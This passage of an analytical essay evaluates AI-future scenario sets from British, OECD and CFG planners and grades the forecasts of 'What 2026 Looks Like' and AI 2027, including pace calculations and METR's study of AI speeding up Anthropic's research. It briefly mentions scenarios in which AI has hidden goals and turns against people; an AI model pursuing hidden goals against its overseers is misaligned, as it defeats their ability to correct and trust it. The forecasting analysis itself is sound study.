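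All three sets treat the pace of progress as a major factor, but they weren't developed independently. Hobbs and his co-author Dexter Docherty advised CFG, and Hobbs also advised on the British revision, so anything they overlooked may be missing from all three.

### Whether the sets improve decisions

Planners mostly want a set judged by the decisions it improves and the range of futures it covers, not by whether one of its scenarios comes true. Range is easier to check. The British set has only one scenario in which AI far outperforms experts, and in that scenario the AI has hidden goals and security scores 1 out of 5. An official who wants to plan for very capable AI that stays under control would do better with CFG's set, which has two endings for Take-off. The OECD's set includes a complete stall, so it covers a wider range of capabilities than the British one, but it covers politics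 much less.

There is little evidence on how these scenario sets affect decisions. CFG cites a 2020 review by Neels that found that foresight work on technology policy has no standard framework and that practical needs often shape its methods, which makes exercises hard to compare. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government use and regularly request its scenarios, and *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* mentions that the OECD's scenarios contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. Demand and citations show that people find the sets useful, but not that the sets improved their decisions.

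In the most detailed case, Britain's health department adapted the scenarios for health and social care, interviewed clinicians, regulators and others, and looked for actions that would work in several futures. The British report describes the process at length but doesn't name a policy that the department changed as a result.

The department also used only three of the five scenarios, because it assumed AI would be highly capable. One of the two it left out was Slow Burn, in which AI progress slows and public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare. The British planners had included disappointing progress to challenge officials' assumptions. The department may have been right that advanced AI would put more strain on its plans, but it did not test how those plans would fare if AI disappointed.

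A fairer test of usefulness would be to give some policy teams a scenario set and others a single forecast, and allow both the same amount of time to revise the same plan. Assessors who didn't know which document each team had received could then rate the plans against events that neither document mentioned. Without such a comparison, any improvement in the plans might come just from spending a few days thinking about the future.

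### Whether a set without probabilities can be wrong

If a set of scenarios runs from a plateau to superintelligence and gives no probabilities, its authors can cite a matching scenario whatever happens. The British planners' set is even harder to prove wrong, because they expect the real future to contain elements of every scenario and perhaps to move from one to another.

These scenario sets are not presented as predictions. The Government Office for Science's original *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* was meant to help officials develop policies that are resilient to risks and seize opportunities. It distinguishes risk, which people can calculate, from deep uncertainty, where even the range of outcomes is unknown. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence in their own predictions for 2030. CFG considered adding likelihoods but left them out because it wanted readers to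 take each possibility seriously and discuss what might lead to it.

A scenario in a set only has to be plausible, which changes what critics can usefully argue about. In "Progress Accelerates", Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Titotal objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had given the same curve too much probability, but most of that objection doesn't apply to "Progress Accelerates".

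A set can still be wrong about what it excludes. CFG ruled out an arms race starting before AI can make research three times faster. If both governments launched rival projects before then, CFG would have been wrong to rule that out, even if one of its five stories later came true.

A scenario can also go out of date. For "Progress Stalls", Hobbs and colleagues assumed that in 2030 AI would have a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours on software tasks. The British report cites a METR figure of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper. Hobbs and colleagues allow that progress could still stall at a higher level, but their four-hour figure was already too low.

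The planners also make some claims about likelihood without giving numbers. CFG says that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The British planners expect a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which implies that Open Frontier, their scenario in which many companies and countries compete at the top, is among the less likely. The OECD's experts mostly expected progress to slow or continue, rather than stall or accelerate. Rough numbers would have made these opinions easier to use and check.

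Officials still need probabilities when a policy is valuable in one scenario and wasteful in the others. Suppose a programme costs £1 billion and would save £8 billion in the one scenario of five where AI takes off, but nothing in the others. An official who gives each scenario a 20 per cent chance expects it to save £1.6 billion and approves it. Another, who gives takeoff a 5 per cent chance, expects it to save £0.4 billion and rejects it.

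A scenario set can't settle this dispute, but planners could use it to work out the probability of takeoff at which the programme breaks even, 12.5 per cent, without forecasting anything themselves. Ministers could then compare that threshold with other people's forecasts. Two officials who put the probability of takeoff at 20 and 40 per cent would find that their disagreement made no difference to this decision, because both estimates are above the threshold.

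## Grading and revising a scenario as the dates arrive

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put dates and figures in their scenarios, so readers can compare them with events. Planners who publish several futures without probabilities leave little to grade. Even with dates and figures, graders have to choose which claims to count, how much weight to give each, and how to score an event that came late or for a different reason.

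### A scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The scenario covers each year up to 2026. He described language models that write "notes to self" before answering, now called chain of thought, and "bureaucracies" of models that call on each other and check their work, much like today's agent frameworks. He also expected AI companies to earn back their training costs within about a year.

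*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the claims for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The published totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, apparently because of an addition error.) The share of claims that were right fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 44 per cent for 2024. The evaluator thought the technical claims had held up better than those about society, and found that none of the wrong claims had been an easy prediction.

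The judges weren't very independent. The evaluator spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write AI 2027, said Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed exceptions, such as American limits on chip exports, which he predicted for mid-2024 but which came in late 2022. The longest review, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), has Kokotajlo judging himself in response to Collier's questions.

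The evaluator and Collier also disagreed about individual claims. Kokotajlo had written that companies wouldn't train substantially bigger models in 2024. The evaluator listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because some companies did train bigger ones.

Kokotajlo accepts that he overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories. His largest error was about AI propaganda, which in his story divides the internet until American liberals and conservatives use separate technology. He told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, but later said the effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone realising. His first answer was better, because people would have noticed a divided internet even though the influence of hidden propaganda is hard to measure.

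A prediction can come true by a different route from the one the forecaster expected. Kokotajlo expected capable AI agents in 2025 because companies would train language models to play games such as Diplomacy. The agents arrived on time, but companies had trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. A grader who checks only dates would mark the prediction fully correct. By the story test, his mistake is fairly small, because he was wrong about the training tasks but right that companies would turn chatbots into agents by letting them practise and rewarding success.

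When asked how much this record should raise people's trust in AI 2027, Kokotajlo said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The earlier scenario covers the steps from predicting text to chatbots, reasoning and agents. AI 2027 covers fewer years but depends on more technical steps, including AI that keeps learning while it works and AI that rapidly improves itself.

### Turning errors into a pace

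In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its newer scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The team's method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it or taking an entirely different course. If events are following it, the team estimates how fast they are moving compared with the scenario, then shifts the remaining dates.

The team expresses the comparison as a pace. At a pace of 50 per cent, everything takes twice as long as the story allows. A date D in the story, counted in years, therefore moves to

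2025.25 + (D − 2025.25) / pace,

where 2025.25 is the beginning of April 2025, when the scenario came out. For this purpose the team treats takeoff as lasting from the start of 2027 to the end. At a pace of 65 per cent, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

That 65 per cent is the team's rounded headline figure. The team first averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, then averaged the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent depending on the kind of average. It also averaged all 15 predictions directly. The table shows how each result changes the dates.

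| Average | Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| By category, highest result | 66% | November 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| Median of 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

Changing the weights moves the start of takeoff by 11 months and its end by about 18, although every row uses the same facts. The direct averages are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. If those seven were exactly on pace, a mean of 75 per cent implies that the other eight averaged

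(15 × 0.75 − 7) / 8 ≈ 53 per cent.

The team preferred the categories because it thinks computing power is less central. It is much less sure what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than how much there will be. The choice seems reasonable, and it gave the team a lower grade than the alternative would have. But the scenario didn't include weights, so a critic or an admirer could choose different ones.

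The team also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved its takeoff forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### What went into the grade

Progress was slowest on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for AI to fix. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Forecasters who responded to a survey were also too optimistic, expecting 88 per cent by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81.

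The scenario's financial predictions had mixed results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas in the scenario the leading company was worth that much in June.

The grade for time horizons depends on which of the team's predictions is used. METR's 80 per cent horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's April 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the team's published graph, which contained errors. The 0.66 figure is better for judging how good the public forecast was, because readers saw the graph, while 1.04 is better for judging whether the scenario's dates are still possible.

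Even this comparison depends on which model is used. If the scenario is on schedule, the old model puts AI's 80 per cent horizon at about three working weeks by the end of 2026. A run of the team's newer model, set by hand to match the scenario, puts it at about a year by then, which is about 17 times as long, or four doublings.

Research uplift got the lowest grade, 17 per cent. Newman assessed whether AI 2027 was coming true on his blog, Second Thoughts, and contrasted this grade with the 80 per cent for revenue. Lifland replied that the 80 per cent averaged revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, with valuation, which had been behind. The 17 per cent measured how fast uplift was changing, not how large it was, and it was so low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of how much AI had been helping when the story began.

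Suppose, for example, that forecasters believe uplift is 1.15 now and predict 1.5 in a year. A year later, they decide that it was 1.02 at the start and is now 1.2. Uplift has then risen by 0.05 from their original starting point, which is 14 per cent of the predicted 0.35 rise, but by 0.18 from the corrected one, which is 51 per cent.

Lifland's explanation is fair but incomplete. The scenario's mechanism depends on the level of uplift as well as its growth, and the team had concluded that AI was helping less than they had previously thought.

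### Misses without a number

AI Futures Project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, but one of the misses concerned a central part of the plot. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the team put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. OpenBrain's lead was the subject of Harms's most serious objection. The error counts against the slowdown ending but doesn't affect the 65 per cent figure.

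A reader pointed out another mismatch between the scenario and events. AI 2027 gives the impression that OpenBrain works with much better AI than it sells, but customers seemed to be getting the best coding agents within about a month. AI Futures Project agreed and said it had forgotten to mention this in its grading. The secrecy matters because the team had told critics that investors and the public wouldn't see most of the progress during takeoff.

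The scenario's account of how AI turns against people is even harder to grade. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued that nobody can mark "the model was aligned" as right or wrong until something goes badly wrong. The grade therefore covers the timeline much better than this account.

### The higher grade of summer 2026

In July 2026 the team raised its estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent, and in August AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, the team's Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

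Some of this rise may have come from changes in what the team graded. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also stopped grading the Chinese company's computing power, for lack of data, and began to estimate public and internal research uplift separately. Dropping old predictions makes sense if the aim is to find out how fast AI is progressing now, but it makes the new figure less useful as a record of how well the authors predicted. It also means that the difference between the old and new grades doesn't show how much AI progress sped up.

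The biggest error in August was on a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the authors accepted that the measure perhaps shouldn't have counted, because AI doesn't improve faster when people pay attention to it. Leaving it out would have made the dates earlier. One reader agreed that the measure belonged in a separate grade, but trusted the survey more than the authors' impression that interest was growing, because the authors mostly hear from people who already care about AI.

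The qualitative predictions for the summer also did worse than those for early 2026. As Harms had expected, the Chinese government apparently hadn't merged its AI projects or "woken up" to the importance of AI. American companies hadn't reached the level of security in the story either. Both misses affect the later plot, in which a newly alarmed China steals OpenBrain's model.

### Where the authors' dates went

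The authors moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. They also changed which milestone they were forecasting, so only rows below with the same milestone can be compared.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
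| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, if nothing slows AI down | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows AI down much | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The third row followed the AI Futures Model, which replaced the model titotal had criticised. The Japanese technology column *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the new model's typical dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, and describes this as a delay of about four years. The comparison is partly between a mode and a median, the mistake the team's January 2026 clarification tried to correct. The Romanian news report *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (Antena 3) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027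 at publication and had since lengthened a little.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reversed most of that change and gave four reasons. The team had switched to METR's revised set of tasks and had results from three new models. It now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

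The last of these is different from the others, because it moves the finishing line. At four months per doubling, going from three years to one saves

log₂ 3 × 4 ≈ 6 months.

Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, and perhaps a third of that came from a lower bar for the capability needed, rather than from faster AI progress. That share would be smaller if later doublings take less time. Seeing a new model is a kind of evidence, but it is harder for others to check than a measured doubling time.

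### Forecasting from research uplift

By August the team wanted a method that relied less on time horizons, since nobody knew what horizon would be enough to replace engineers. It chose coding uplift, or how much faster engineers work with AI. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20, which give

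log₂ [(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] × 5 ≈ 21 months,

or May 2028.

Nobody knew the present uplift. METR's first controlled trial, with tools from early 2025, had found that AI made experienced programmers slower. A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Changing the uplift in the equation from 2 to 1.04 delays the milestone to about April 2030, and changing it to 4 brings the milestone forward to autumn 2027.

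A given coding uplift also means a much smaller uplift for research as a whole, because experiments still have to wait for chips.

The team used revenue as a third method and got similar dates from all three. Kokotajlo thought this was some reason for confidence, because he chose his inputs before working out the results. But AI Futures Project admitted that the authors might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before choosing his inputs. Since the inputs came from the same few people, all three methods could easily share a mistake.

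### Evidence, repairs and new definitions

Someone who reads only the dates can't tell why they moved. The main changes were of quite different kinds.

| Change | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to the original model | Repair | Later |
| New models with longer time horizons, April 2026 | Evidence | Earlier |
| A lower requirement for an Automated Coder, April 2026 | Judgment about the finishing line | Earlier |
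| Allowing time to train models with new methods, August 2026 | Repair | Slower takeoff |
| Forecasting only what happens if nothing slows AI down, August 2026 | Redefinition | Earlier, other things equal |
| METR's report on Anthropic, November 2026 | Evidence | Much earlier |

The redefinition deserves more attention than it got. The authors admitted that they hadn't made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that their own assumptions about this had differed. From August, all their forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically possible. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI milestone has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 if there is no pause in development, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of a pause that would certainly prevent it. Her unconditional forecast is 40 per cent. If she switches to publishing the forecast that assumes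 no pause, her figure rises by 10 percentage points even though nothing has happened.

The new definition makes sense for a group that wants governments to slow AI down, but it makes the forecasts harder to grade. If companies pause for six months and the milestone is a year late, a grader has to work out how much of the delay the pause caused.

### The measure that went from last to first

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

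Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. That agrees with METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario had a 1.9-fold speed-up by the end of 2026, but only for software research, whereas METR's figure covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power.

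Research uplift had been the scenario's worst grade in February, but nine months later the nearest equivalent measure was ahead of schedule. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

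When the team kept only the runs of its model that matched the 1.7, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The present had been so unlikely under this model that its predictions about the future may also be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't say with any confidence where the error was. Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One of those methods assumes no further acceleration, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the model.

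It depends heavily on one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate real progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave very little weight to Slack polls in which staff said AI made them up to 12 times as productive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could show other companies how to speed up.

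METR is a more independent judge than the scenario's authors, which makes this the best test so far of whether AI speeds up AI research, but other people can't repeat it. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Those models also weaken the earlier criticism that companies sell their best AI almost immediately, since Anthropic had finished training one of them in July.

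### When "the same story, later" is a fair reading

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found that many political experts whose forecasts failed kept the theory behind them. They said they were wrong only about the timing, the conditions for the forecast hadn't been met, an outside shock had intervened, or the predicted event had almost happened. Experts who had been wrong used such explanations much more than experts who had been right, who seldom wondered whether they had only been lucky. Tetlock didn't claim that these explanations are always false.

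The pace method turns the first of these defences into a formula. For any positive pace the team enters, the equation gives the same events at different dates, so it can never predict that an event won't happen. Only the earlier step, in which the team checks whether events are still following the story, could lead them to abandon the story. The August definition also allows the second defence.

The team has behaved better than Tetlock's experts in some ways. It published the figures that looked bad and moved its dates in both directions. In November it said that its August forecasts had been badly wrong, which a group merely protecting its theory would have had no need to do.

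The more serious problem is that AI 2027 could earn a good grade for 2025 and early 2026 even if its mechanism, AI speeding up research, had failed, because AI contributes little to research in the early chapters. The table shows how fast progress would be at different points in the story, compared with the scenario, if AI gave researchers no help and everything else went as predicted. Like the team's original model, it assumes that half of progress comes from better algorithms and that AI speeds up only that half.

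| Point in the story | Research uplift | Pace without any help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 80% |
| January 2027 | 3 | 50% |
| AI surpasses the best researchers | 25 | 8% |

With an uplift of 1.5, for example, the scenario's progress is (1.5 + 1) / 2 = 1.25 times as fast as it would be without AI, so progress without AI would run at 1 / 1.25 = 80 per cent of the scenario's pace. The August grade of 70 to 90 per cent is therefore about what we would expect if the scenario's central mechanism didn't exist. The authors partly recognised this in February, when they doubted that anyone could be very confident by the end of 2026 about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

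"The same story, later" is therefore a fair reading when people can see the mechanism working and can measure what is slowing it. If AI doubled the speed of research but a war cut the supply of chips, it would be right to move the dates back. If benchmark scores kept rising for years while research went no faster, moving the dates would only protect the theory from contrary evidence. METR's findings are some evidence that the mechanism is working.

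A delay may change the events of a scenario even if its mechanism works. In a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, the team said that a new scenario with later dates wouldn't just be the original plot stretched out. At 65 per cent of the pace, a one-year takeoff lasts 18 months, so the committee that votes on whether to slow down might face closer rivals and a better-prepared government.

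### Holding sceptics to the same standard

Sceptics can get the timing wrong too. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to take about 13 years to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. It took three, so progress on this question was more than four times as fast as they predicted. Events have moved at 65 per cent of the pace AI 2027 predicted, which means they took about one and a half times as long. One question can't represent a whole forecast, but a sceptic who calls AI 2027 refuted because it was too fast should also call forecasts refuted when they were too slow.

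Optimists have also made many failed predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* grades many people's dated claims, including one that AI would score 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2 per cent. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, so comparing both groups' predictions with the actual scores gives some information about who is right.

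The dates in the sceptical list *My AI Predictions for 2027* and in Basch's bet that there will be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028 haven't arrived yet. Both put their authors at risk of being wrong in public, a risk titotal chose to avoid. Their reasons need grading along with their dates, as Kokotajlo's did for his forecast of agents in 2025. For example, if governments stop AI development in early 2027, Basch will probably win his $100, but that wouldn't show that the technology was incapable of automating coding. The AI 2027 team's newer forecasts exclude such a case, but the published terms of Basch's bet don't.

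*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a format that both sides could adopt. For each of five kinds of task, from playing video games to mathematics, the author named an easier task that they thought AI had an 80 per cent chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20 per cent chance. The author was too sceptical if AI does nearly all the harder tasks, and too optimistic if it fails at most of the easier ones. A sceptic of AI 2027 could do the same for research uplift by naming a level that, if reached by the end of 2027, would show that their theory was wrong.
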